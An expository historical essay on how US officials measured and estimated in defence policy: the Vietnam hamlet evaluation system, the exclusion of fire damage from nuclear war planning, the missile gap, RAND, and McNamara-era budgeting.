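The Army commissioned a study of the system within its first year. Starting in August 1967, Pool, Fowler and colleagues visited 40 districts and interviewed the advisers for *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). In 28 of these districts, Vietnamese students also interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The team used the interviews to grade each hamlet by the system's own criteria, then compared these grades with the advisers'.

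The team measured agreement with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Source of the comparison ratings | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The team's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The advisers agreed with other observers fairly well about security but poorly about development, where they were also much more optimistic than anyone else. Their scores were within one letter grade of the villagers' scores in 68.9% of hamlets, barely more than the 66.8% expected by chance. This does not prove that the advisers were wrong, because the interviewers could ask villagers about only 16 of the 35 topics on the form, and villagers knew too little about security for the team to compare that separately.

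Pool and colleagues still concluded that the system was "basically sound" for judging whole districts and the country, though not for looking up a particular condition in a particular hamlet. Part of their evidence was that in 20 of the 28 districts the adviser's average was within one letter grade of the analysts' average. This is a weak test because more than 80% of the hamlets in the sample had a B or a C, so two raters who knew very little could often have come that close. The better argument for the system is that it measured trends. If an adviser is always half a grade too generous, his scores can still show whether a district is improving.

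Even the agreement on security may make the advisers' scores look more accurate than they were. Three quarters of the advisers used the Vietnamese district chief as a source, and nearly half used village and hamlet chiefs, so when an adviser and a hamlet chief agreed, the adviser may have been repeating what the chief had told him. More than half of the advisers had no working knowledge of Vietnamese. Only 16 of the 39 for whom the team had figures visited at least 80% of their hamlets. The interviewers never entered the hamlets with the lowest grades, because it was too dangerous, so nobody checked those scores.

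Pool and colleagues tested whether advisers inflated their grades, as units inflated body counts, by following the grades over each adviser's tour. They found no upward drift, but still urged the Army to judge advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, and to stop superiors from making them justify every change. Because the Army paid for the study, its favourable conclusion warrants some suspicion, but the team published the low correlations that allow a reader to dispute it.

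### Tet and the redesign

At the end of January 1968, before the team had finished its report, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive. Just before the offensive, the system rated about two thirds of South Vietnam's population as relatively secure. That share fell to about 60% in February, and by the end of the year it had risen above its pre-Tet level.

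Advisers who only wanted to show progress would not have reported such a fall in the scores, so the system was measuring something real. But it had given no warning, because the scores described only conditions in the hamlets. The enemy could gather forces elsewhere and send them past a quiet hamlet into a city without changing that hamlet's grade. Officials who read "two thirds relatively secure" as a sign that the enemy was nearly beaten were drawing a conclusion that the scores could not support.

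Starting in July 1969, the Pentagon replaced the original worksheet with HES/70. Advisers now answered fixed questions about each hamlet and village, some monthly and others quarterly, and a computer turned the answers into scores. The US National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023) includes the decision tables used to combine answers into partial scores and then an overall score. Advisers no longer chose the grades themselves, which made it harder to aim for a particular result, but they could still give wrong answers and still depended on the same local officials.

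### What researchers later learned from the scores

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, uses the rounding of hamlet scores to estimate how American bombing affected the hamlets. The computer calculated each score as a decimal and then rounded it to a whole number. Military planners, who used the scores in deciding where to send air strikes, saw only the rounded version. Hamlets at 2.49 and 2.51 were practically the same, but planners saw a 2 and a 3. Hamlets just below a threshold received more bombing than those just above it, so comparing the two groups is a little like running an experiment in which chance picks the targets.

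Dell and Querubin found that bombing backfired, increasing the military and political activity of the Viet Cong, weakening local government and reducing villagers' participation in non-communist civic life. They also compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of the boundary between a military region run by the Marines, who put more effort into winning villagers over, and one run by the Army, which relied more on firepower. Insurgent attacks were more common on the Army's side, and attitudes to the United States and the South Vietnamese government were worse.

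The rounding method can work with inaccurate scores as long as the errors are about the same just above and just below each threshold. That seems likely, because an adviser who could not see the decimals could not deliberately push a hamlet over a threshold. The evidence of harm may still be biased where it comes from the advisers' own later answers, because an adviser who knew about the bombing might have expected trouble and reported more of it.

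The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the scores differently in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009), as a map of who controlled each hamlet, to test a theory about when guerrillas kill selected civilians. The theory predicts that they do so mostly where they have the upper hand but not full control, because they have little need to where their control is complete and cannot find out who is informing on them where they are weak. The Vietnamese data fitted this pattern. Control is mainly a matter of security, the area in which Pool and colleagues had found the advisers' grades most reliable.

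The system has also had military admirers. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, wanted a similar system for Afghanistan, where he thought commanders were again focusing too much on enemy attacks and too little on the population.

### The McNamara fallacy

The best-known criticism of these methods comes from a book about business. In *Corporate Priorities* (1972), the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described four steps that people now call the McNamara fallacy:

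1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this was fine as far as it went.
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. He called this artificial and misleading.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure isn't important, which he called blindness.
4. Say that what is hard to measure doesn't exist, which he called suicide.

The second step fits Vietnam well. The development grades put numbers on matters about which advisers and other observers hardly agreed, and the crossover calculation left out the enemy's willingness to take losses. The last two steps fit McNamara less well. He asked for the hamlet system because he thought that conditions in the villages mattered and that existing reports neglected them. He had also lost his early confidence by the time he helped set the attrition goal at the Honolulu meeting in February 1966. Daddis recounts that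 two months earlier, when President Johnson asked whether it was true that no military action could make victory certain, McNamara agreed and added that they had been too optimistic.

### How far systems analysis was to blame

The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022) retells a joke from the last years of the war that sums up the usual story. In 1969, officials feed a Pentagon computer all the data on the United States and North Vietnam, from population to tanks, and ask when they will win, and the computer answers that they won in 1964.

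Alain Enthoven ran the Systems Analysis office that McNamara had set up in the Pentagon. In *How Much Is Enough?*, he and his colleague K. Wayne Smith complained that there had been too little analysis of the war, and they did not think that analysis had steered it. "No one," they wrote, "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war." The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, dismissed the informal studies that Enthoven offered, according to *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of the book. Enthoven and Smith added that their office's pilot studies had discredited the body count and had shown that the enemy had enough men to fight on for years even if the inflated figures were true.

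Both men had an obvious interest in saying this after the war had gone wrong. Their office's papers are better evidence, because analysts wrote them at the time. The office published fifty issues of a *Southeast Asia Analysis Report* from January 1967 to January 1972, and Thayer (1975) collected them in full in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. "The Strategy of Attrition", a May 1967 article, examined which side decided when to fight. The analysts classified 56 firefights from 1966, using detailed accounts by two writers who had studied the fighting. In 47 (84%) the enemy had willingly stood and fought, and in 44 the enemy had the advantage of surprise.

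The analysts then turned to the Army's own reports on 77 operations, which listed 9,458 enemy killed or captured. The reports described only 38% of these losses clearly enough to classify. Of the classifiable losses, excluding those from causes such as air strikes, artillery and mines, 62% came from fights the enemy had sought. That percentage could be well off because so many cases were missing, but a separate Army study of other battles, from late 1965 and early 1966, had found that the enemy started 88% of them. The analysts concluded that an enemy who found the losses too high could fight less, and that attrition would then fail unless American tactics changed.

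The office returned to the question in September 1968. If the Americans controlled the pace of the war, enemy deaths should have risen when allied forces carried out more operations. The analysts found little or no such relationship. In July 1968, for example, enemy deaths fell sharply although the allies were operating at a very high rate. Enemy attacks accounted for about 85% of the variation in combat deaths on both sides, but this is weaker evidence than the missing effect of allied operations, since any large attack is likely to kill people on both sides. The analysts estimated that the enemy could go on for at least three more years even at the loss rates of early 1968, which included the Tet offensive.

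So Enthoven and Smith were telling the truth about their office's doubts. Their claim that it had little influence is also plausible, though harder to check. The *Analysis Report* carried a notice on its first page that it was not an official publication, and its first issue appeared almost a year after the Honolulu meeting set the attrition goal. In *Oral History Transcript*, an interview for the Johnson presidential library, Enthoven (1968) recalled travelling to Hawaii about once a month in 1966 to review whether factories were making enough bombs for Vietnam, which was work on supply rather than strategy.

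The office sent about 350 copies of its report each month to readers including the White House, the CIA and commanders in Vietnam, and it printed rebuttals from officers. In June 1967 a State Department official wrote that an item in the May issue, which included the article on attrition, had been the basis for a note to "the Secretary". Some readers complained that the wide circulation made the articles look as if the Secretary of Defense had approved them.

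The distinction between McNamara and his analysts explains much of the disagreement. McNamara helped set the attrition goal and asked for the hamlet system, so he bears a good part of the responsibility for how the government measured the war. But the Army chose how to fight and produced the body count, and the CIA designed the hamlet system. The Wilson Quarterly's *Lessons* (1983) found that older Army officers tended to blame civilians, above all McNamara, while younger ones tended to blame the senior generals. The systems analysts mostly studied the results, and from May 1967 anyone who received their reports could read why counting the dead would not show who was winning.

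## Fire damage left out of nuclear war plans

Unlike the hamlet grades in Vietnam, which put numbers on conditions that advisers could hardly judge, American nuclear war plans left out fire damage because planners thought nobody could predict it. From the 1950s on, they calculated only what a bomb's blast would destroy, although over a city the fires could destroy a much larger area. *Whole World on Fire* (Eden 2003), a history by a Stanford researcher, traces how this happened and argues that the omission led the United States to build more warheads than its plans needed. Some weapons specialists agree that planners left fire out but doubt that they could have included it much earlier.

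### How planners calculated damage

By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts were giving each kind of target a vulnerability number, which rated how much blast it could withstand. In the mature system, a letter showed whether the main danger to the target was overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure that crushes buildings, or the wind behind the shock front, which knocks things over. A digit corrected for yield, the energy of the explosion, because the blast wave from a larger bomb lasts longer and can do more damage at the same pressure. In a 2001 study of the American war plan, the Natural Resources Defense Council published such ratings for aircraft, ships, weapon stores and other targets.

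Planners used the rating and the yield to calculate the radius within which a bomb would probably cause the required damage. They then allowed for how far the bomb might miss to work out the probability that one bomb would be enough. If this probability was lower than the plan required, they could assign another bomb to the target.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the blast from one bomb has a 60% chance of destroying a factory and the plan requires 90%. The factory has a 40% chance of surviving one bomb, 16% of surviving two and 6.4% of surviving three, so the planner assigns three. This calculation leaves out fire, which could also destroy the factory. If fire has a chance *f* of doing so, independently of the blast, the chance of surviving one bomb falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × (1 − *f*).

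| Chance that fire destroys the factory | Success with one bomb | Success with two bombs | Bombs needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (fire left out) | 60% | 84% | 3 |
| 40% | 76% | 94% | 2 |
| 80% | 92% | 99% | 1 |

Leaving fire out gives the same answer as setting its chance to zero. A planner who cannot tell whether the true figure is 40% or 80% still has good reason to think that three bombs are too many. The table slightly overstates the effect of fire, since rain that stopped one fire would probably stop the next. But even if both fires always succeeded or failed together, two bombs would still reach 90% in the middle row. The zero is easy to overlook because a formula with no term for fire looks complete. So does a reactor study that omits a cause of accidents, or an AI risk model that omits a scenario.

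### Blast and fire from a one-megaton bomb

*Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986) compares the blast and fire effects of a one-megaton bomb, about eighty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If the bomb exploded about 6,500 feet up, the overpressure four miles away would be five pounds per square inch, enough to flatten a wooden house. A circle with a four-mile radius covers about 50 square miles.

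To estimate fire damage, Postol assumed a burst at 8,000 feet and visibility of 10 to 12 miles. Under those conditions, fires could start simultaneously up to 12 kilometres (about 7.5 miles) away and merge into a mass fire, in which rising hot air pulls in winds that can reach hurricane force. The fire would cover about 175 square miles, three and a half times the area where the blast would flatten houses, and reach almost twice as far.

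The outer edge is the weakest part of the estimate, and Postol called it highly speculative. The heat there would be about 10 calories per square centimetre, enough to light some curtains and thin fabrics. Brode and Small's *Fire in Targeting Urban/Industrial Areas* (c. 1983) puts the chance of a fire that destroys the building at only 10% for 11 calories and 50% for 22. A mass fire near the edge would therefore depend heavily on flames spreading between buildings and on fires started by the blast, which would still be strong enough to knock down interior walls, break gas pipes and overturn stoves.

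As bombs get more powerful, the distance at which they can start fires grows faster than the distance at which their blast does damage. Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so its reach grows with the square root of the yield, or more slowly if the air absorbs some of it. A bomb eight times as powerful therefore doubles the reach of its blast but, in perfectly clear air, multiplies the reach of its heat by 2.8.

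The height of the explosion also affects the comparison between fire and blast damage. Eden's best-known example is a 300-kiloton bomb bursting 1,500 feet above the Pentagon and burning 40 to 65 square miles. The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that this height favours fire, because a higher burst spreads the blast over a wider area. In *Book Review on Fire* (2005), his reply to letters, he put the appropriate height at about 5,000 feet. Harold Brode, the physicist who wrote the paper with Small, answered that a low burst makes sense against a building with important rooms underground. Postol's comparison is less open to Zimmerman's objection because his blast figures use the burst height that maximises the area of heavy blast damage.

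### Why planners had methods only for blast

Eden traces the omission to American air intelligence, which before the atomic bomb specialised in destroying particular buildings with high explosives. This focus shaped the postwar survey of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The surveyors recorded the fires in detail, but Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, found places where they complained that fire damage made it harder to measure the blast damage. The engineers who then built the vulnerability system were experts on how structures respond to force, and nobody with comparable expertise in fire joined them.

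The nuclear tests of the 1950s widened the gap. Postol describes test houses in Nevada that engineers had painted white to reflect the heat, fitted with metal blinds and left without gas or electricity, so that they would not burn before the blast arrived. Lewis (2005), who worked on weapons tests from 1951, recalled in *Book Review on Fire* that the engineers tested heat and blast separately to keep them from interacting. This was a sensible way to measure blast, but as results from these "sterile" structures gradually replaced the Japanese data, fire received less attention.

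According to Eden's article in *Physics & Society* (2005), the neglect of fire damage reinforced itself. Because planners were skilled at predicting blast, they came to see it as inherently predictable. They had no method for predicting fire and came to believe it was unpredictable, so they saw no reason to look for one.

People elsewhere in the government did study fire. A 1952 RAND report co-written by Charles Hitch warned that a five-megaton bomb on a city would probably cause a firestorm up to four miles out. In the 1960s, civil defence officials funded a large programme of fire research because they needed to know which parts of American cities would burn. Chandler, Storey and Tangren studied nearly 2,000 fires for that programme in *Prediction of fire spread following nuclear explosions* (1963). Eden's account is therefore more convincing about one group of planners than about American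 science.

Eden (2005), in her letter to *Book Review on Fire*, rejects the simpler explanation that the Air Force ignored fire because it wanted more bombs. Lewis and Brode, who both knew the programme from inside, also denied that there was a conspiracy. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, by Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), adds that the nuclear weapons community had a reason to count fire, since each weapon would then look more effective. That reason applies to an officer assigning a fixed stock of bombs, but less to a service arguing for a bigger stock.

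One document does point towards suppression. In 1957 John Morse, a naval captain at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed one of its own studies and destroyed every copy. According to Morse, the study had counted the "bonus" effects planners usually overlooked and found that smaller weapons could suffice. This is one man's account, and the only bonus effect he named was fallout, but it makes it harder to attribute the omission of fire damage entirely to habit.

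### The objections of 1960

In 1960 a new joint staff at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force, drew up the first unified American plan for nuclear war. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects declassified papers in which three senior officials objected to how the plan treated damage.

Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had an aide write to the head of Strategic Air Command that counting only blast damage may have made the number of weapons unrealistically high. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, made the same complaint to the President after visiting the command's headquarters, and warned of "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that there would certainly be many firestorms outside the area of blast damage. Burke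 had a motive to find fault because he was fighting the Air Force for control of nuclear planning, but Kistiakowsky had no stake in that dispute.

The planning staff replied in a study of June 1961, after Eisenhower and Gates had left office. They noted that the spread of fire depends on many conditions and concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur", partly because Nagasaki, unlike Hiroshima, had not had one. Postol has since argued that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, which its valley channelled uphill like a chimney. But even on the staff's own reading, one of the two cities attacked with atomic bombs had burned in a firestorm. Two cases are too few to give a reliable probability, but they do not support setting the probability at zero.

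### Whether anyone could predict the fires

The planners had a reasonable case for leaving out fire damage, because they had to be sure of destroying their targets and fire might not contribute. Cloud or fog can block much of a bomb's heat, and what burns depends on the buildings and their contents. Frankel and colleagues add that the blast wave may blow out many of the first fires, and that concrete and steel cities may resist firestorms better than wooden ones. Zimmerman (2005), in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, points out that reliable methods for calculating fire damage did not appear until the 1980s.

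Brode and Small tested how much these uncertainties affected the calculated reach of fire damage from a one-megaton bomb. They assigned a middle value and a range to each of nine factors, including visibility, building types and firefighting. Moving all nine from one standard deviation below the middle to one above doubled the distance, and moving them from two below to two above increased it fivefold.

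This range looks much wider than the one for blast. A 1990 guide for military targeters, which Eden cites, says that predictions of how far a given blast pressure will reach can be wrong by up to 30% either way, so the longest distance is a little under twice the shortest. Eden claims that fire is as predictable as blast, but Brode and Small's wider band for fire does not support her claim.

But Brode and Small's method exaggerated the uncertainty. It assumed the air would be unusually clear, the buildings unusually flammable and the firefighters unusually ineffective all at once. If nine factors vary independently and matter equally, setting each one standard deviation high makes the combined result three standard deviations high, and a result at least that high happens about once in 700 cases. Brode and Small also covered cities in general, so knowing the particular target and its weather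 would narrow the range further.

In a separate calculation, Brode and Small found complete fire damage out to five miles even under the heaviest cloud they considered. Some of their assumptions favoured fire, since they had the air let through more heat than their middle values would allow and gave the buildings unusually flammable contents. They also used a rule of thumb that fire spread doubles the chance of a building burning. The five-mile figure is therefore rough and probably too high, but it is well above zero.

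Planners also tolerated more uncertainty about blast than about fire. They rejected an uncertain calculation for fire but accepted an idealised one for blast over flat ground. Hills, temperature layers in the air and dust from heated ground can all change a blast wave considerably, and Frankel and colleagues write that current prediction tools largely ignore these effects.

### The attempt to add fire

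Brode's team began developing a method for war planners to predict fire damage in the late 1970s, first with money from the Federal Emergency Management Agency and then from the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on weapons effects. The funding grew after 1983, when scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Progress was slow, and Zimmerman notes that someone wrote to Brode in 1988 that the use of fire predictions was still a long way off.

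By the early 1990s, Brode's team was working with the war planners. Together they predicted the combined damage from fire and blast for 50 sample targets and then for 300, and showed how to fit the results into the existing vulnerability system. The government came close to adopting the method early in 1991, according to Eden's Forum on Physics and Society article, but had shelved the project by the end of the year.

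Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research. He thought that fire was unpredictable and that planners did not need to measure it because the attack was already devastating enough. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden. Better predictions would not have answered his second objection. It was also an odd reason to leave fire out, because if the attack was already more than sufficient, counting fire damage might have shown that fewer weapons would be enough.

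Frankel and colleagues judge the science more harshly than Eden does, writing that the efforts to build a reliable prediction tool "were all judged failures". Frankel knew the work well because he had overseen Brode and Small's early research for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The records of the decision to stop were still classified when Burr wrote, so it is hard to say whether the method was unsound or only failed to persuade senior officers. But Frankel and colleagues accept that a statistical estimate of fire's share of the total damage is possible, even if nobody can predict what will happen to a particular building. Such an estimate would have been enough to replace the zero for fire damage when officials were deciding how many weapons to build.

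Interest in fire damage revived for a time in the mid-1990s, and Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for the Pentagon in 2000. In October 2004, Eden reported that the war plan still did not count fire as a way of destroying its targets.

### Effects on the arsenal and on estimates of deaths

Leaving out fire damage raised the number of weapons that seemed necessary, though the size of the increase is uncertain. The omission mattered most for factories, headquarters and government buildings in cities. Brode and Small note that the massive building of a power station at Hiroshima survived the blast, but fire gutted the inside. Fire would do little damage to a missile silo or a runway, so counting it would not have reduced the number of weapons aimed at such targets.

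Planners also demanded very heavy damage. Burke complained that facilities at Hiroshima that never worked again would not have counted as destroyed under the plan. Because the standards were so high, some of the extra weapons would have stayed in the plan even if planners had counted fire damage, and planners could have aimed any weapons they saved at new targets. Eden calls the underestimate of fire damage an important part of the explanation for arsenals of tens of thousands of warheads, which seems fair as long as it is not taken as the whole explanation.

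Assuming no fire is cautious when a planner wants to be certain of destroying a factory, but reckless when a president wants to know how many people an attack would kill. Postol estimated that counting fire could multiply the expected deaths from large bombs in or near cities by two to four. In May 2002, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, American officials wanted to warn both governments what a nuclear exchange would do. Their intelligence assessment put the dead at twelve million, but Eden found that it had left out deaths from mass fire.

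## The missile gap and McNamara's Pentagon

Habit probably did more than self-interest to keep fire damage out of the war plans, but self-interest is harder to dismiss as a reason for the high estimates of Soviet missiles. From 1957 to 1961, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), many more than the United States. Politicians called the difference the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers. The Air Force made the highest long-range forecasts, and it stood to gain bombers and missiles if Congress believed them. Robert McNamara, who took over the Pentagon in 1961, wanted analysts who didn't work for the military services.

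### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap followed a similar scare about bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes it in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the missile gap. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force intelligence assumed that the factory had built about twice that many, that it would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would follow. The official estimate of 1956 was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States, which was about the number that American studies of likely targets had concluded it would need.

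CIA economists checked the Air Force's Bison forecast against tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The forecast could be right only if the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building batches of five, so the forecast was about double what it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA.

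The argument ended when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast and in November estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan thinks the Air Force changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. The matching numbers are some evidence for this, but a fresh calculation could have given a similar figure. In 1960 the agencies calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers would very probably cripple American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites.

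### How the estimates differed

The agencies published their joint judgements as National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record a dissent. The table shows how many ICBM launchers they expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961, when the true number was four.

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
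| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

The forecasts for mid-1963 were further apart. In August 1960, according to a declassified note to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA forecast 400 Soviet launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The Soviet Union had 91 in mid-1963.

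These numbers came partly from assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted. The United States Intelligence Board's February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, called its judgement of Soviet goals its critical feature. Most members thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed imminent. The Air Force thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority" and would therefore keep building, up to 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. By August the agencies had conceded that calculations of how many missiles the Soviet Union needed depended too heavily on their assumptions to be a reliable guide.

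Service interests explain the disagreement over missile numbers better than they explain the error that everyone shared. The services read much the same evidence, and the high figures suited the Air Force while the low ones suited the Army and Navy, which looks like institutional capture. But in February 1960 the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also expected a number near the top of the 140–200 range, and its June 1961 figure of 75 to 125 was higher than the CIA's. The CIA had no missile budget either, and its August 1960 figure was nearly forty times too high.

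The Air Force also held back information. In early 1960 it briefed the Intelligence Board on a long list of suspected launch sites without giving the supporting data to the agencies' joint missile committee. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the data from his own service. A working group then checked about 95 places and could confirm only the already known test range. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the episode in 1968, wrote that the agencies had shared all their evidence, but this was untrue for at least those weeks.

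Companies also had a stake in the missile estimates. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to be president, brought Lanphier to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to make the charge. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests and had noticed that the Soviet Union had not fired one for some time.

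### How much was honest uncertainty

The estimators lacked evidence, and some of them admitted it. Stoertz's papers, in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), include a February 1961 briefing note by Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates. Kent was confident about Soviet missile tests, which American sensors could follow, but the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt obliged to give them because the missile was the one threat the United States couldn't answer.

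Soviet secrecy and boasting made matters worse. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The U-2 spy plane photographed the test ranges but not most of the areas where missiles might be. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down one of the planes.

The agencies also missed a Soviet decision. They later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and to press on with a better design. The first missile was huge, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Because the tests continued, it was reasonable to expect a large deployment, and an analyst with no stake in the answer could easily have made the same mistake.

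The estimators reasoned less well about the missing launch sites. Stoertz wrote that they refused to take a lack of firm evidence of deployment as proof that there was none. They were right that it wasn't proof, but a failed search was still some evidence against deployment. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, the CIA analysts in charge of the problem, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

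Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst thinks a large and a small programme equally likely. A search would find a site 60% of the time if the programme were large and 10% if it were small. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a large programme falls from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. A second, independent search that finds nothing reduces it to about 16%. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army similarly argued that setting aside these negative signs led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

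### What the satellites showed

In August 1960 the first successful flight of Corona, the CIA's spy satellite, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. But the estimates did not change much for another year. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), issued in June, still could not establish whether the agencies had found so few sites because their coverage was poor or because there were few to find.

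Better photographs that summer showed launch complexes under construction and ruled out many suspected ones. Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the actual number for that date.

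The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and 250 for mid-1963. This dissent is better evidence of bias than its earlier ones, because the new information had persuaded all the other agencies, including those that had once agreed with it. The Air Force still had an argument, since the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half the most likely areas. But its forecast for 1963 was nearly three times the actual number.

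### RAND and its sponsor

When RAND left Douglas Aircraft in 1948, it escaped one conflict of interest but still depended on the Air Force for most of its money. The Ford Foundation guaranteed its credit and gave it an interest-free loan, which helped it put up its own building. Hounshell finds that the Air Force came to need RAND as well. In 1962, RAND refused to accept tighter control, and after the dispute the Air Force's negotiator reported that he had agreed to RAND's terms "with a gun at our head".

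Sponsorship still influenced what RAND studied. RAND wrote its first report, on satellites, in less than a month in 1946 because the Army Air Forces did not want to fall behind the Navy. Its later work on missiles helped the Air Force win control of ICBM development.

RAND also depended on outside agencies for its estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and Kaplan points out that its analysts had no way of knowing how little evidence lay behind those estimates. They could calculate correctly how many missiles it would take to destroy the American bomber force and still exaggerate the danger, because the agencies had overestimated how many the Soviet Union had. Hounshell reports that RAND's researchers then helped John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign promote what he calls a "trumped-up" missile gap. But RAND did not simply repeat Air Force intelligence, since one of its vice-presidents later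 sat on the panel of experts that concluded, in September 1961, that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads.

McNamara brought many RAND researchers into the Pentagon, and his office began paying for RAND studies that often contradicted the Air Force. The Air Force responded by building up its own analysis staff, and in 1966 RAND decided to expand into domestic policy. Finding other sponsors helped RAND become less dependent on the Air Force, its first sponsor.

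### McNamara's budget

RAND's economists had designed a new budgeting system for the Air Force, which rejected it. McNamara adopted it for the whole Pentagon as the planning, programming and budgeting system, and put the RAND economist Charles Hitch in charge of its budget.

1. Officials grouped forces by purpose instead of by service, so that the Air Force's missiles and the Navy's missile submarines appeared in the same programme.
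2. They compared different ways of achieving each purpose by cost and effect. Alain Enthoven's Systems Analysis office reviewed the services' proposals and made comparisons of its own.
3. They set out the approved forces and their costs for several years ahead.
4. They turned the first year of this plan into the budget request to Congress.

The third step was meant to stop what analysts called "foot-in-the-door" spending. A new aircraft might cost $100 million in its first year and $3 billion over five years. A one-year budget shows only the first figure, and by the time the five-year cost becomes clear, the aircraft has factories and supporters that make it hard to cancel.

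In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense, credited McNamara with great savings, mostly from ending waste that served nobody's purpose. Once the obvious waste was gone, the analyses became more complicated but did not necessarily save as much.

### Why it was harder outside the Pentagon

In 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's planning, programming and budgeting system. Schlesinger warned that the Pentagon had been "an abnormally easy place" to apply it. A 1958 law let the Secretary of Defense overrule the services, and few voters lost anything by his decisions except when he closed bases. He could also draw on years of existing research. The head of a civilian department often presided over agencies with their own allies in Congress, and many civilian problems crossed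 departments. For example, at least six federal agencies dealt with land, water and minerals.

Civilian agencies often didn't have the basic figures. When a Senate committee asked how much federal money New York City received, nobody could say whether it was closer to half a billion dollars or a billion. Politicians also had good reason to avoid full cost estimates, since they gained support by announcing programmes while their costs were still low. A 1956 law already required five-year cost estimates for new programmes, but the government had ignored it. The Nixon administration dropped the new system for civilian agencies in 1971.

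### Schlesinger on bias

Schlesinger was more worried about where the numbers came from than about the mathematics. He argued that information is a form of power, so an established agency will tend to hide some of its data and release much of the rest "in warped form". The Air Force's list of launch sites fits this description, though Schlesinger was writing mainly about civilian agencies.

His second point was that officials question an analysis closely only when they dislike its conclusion. The Bureau of Reclamation had justified a dam at Marble Canyon, in Arizona, by assuming that it would run at an average of 80% of capacity. The bureau later lowered this figure to 50%. If the dam's total cost stayed the same, each unit of electricity would cost 60% more, but nobody made the bureau redo its calculations.

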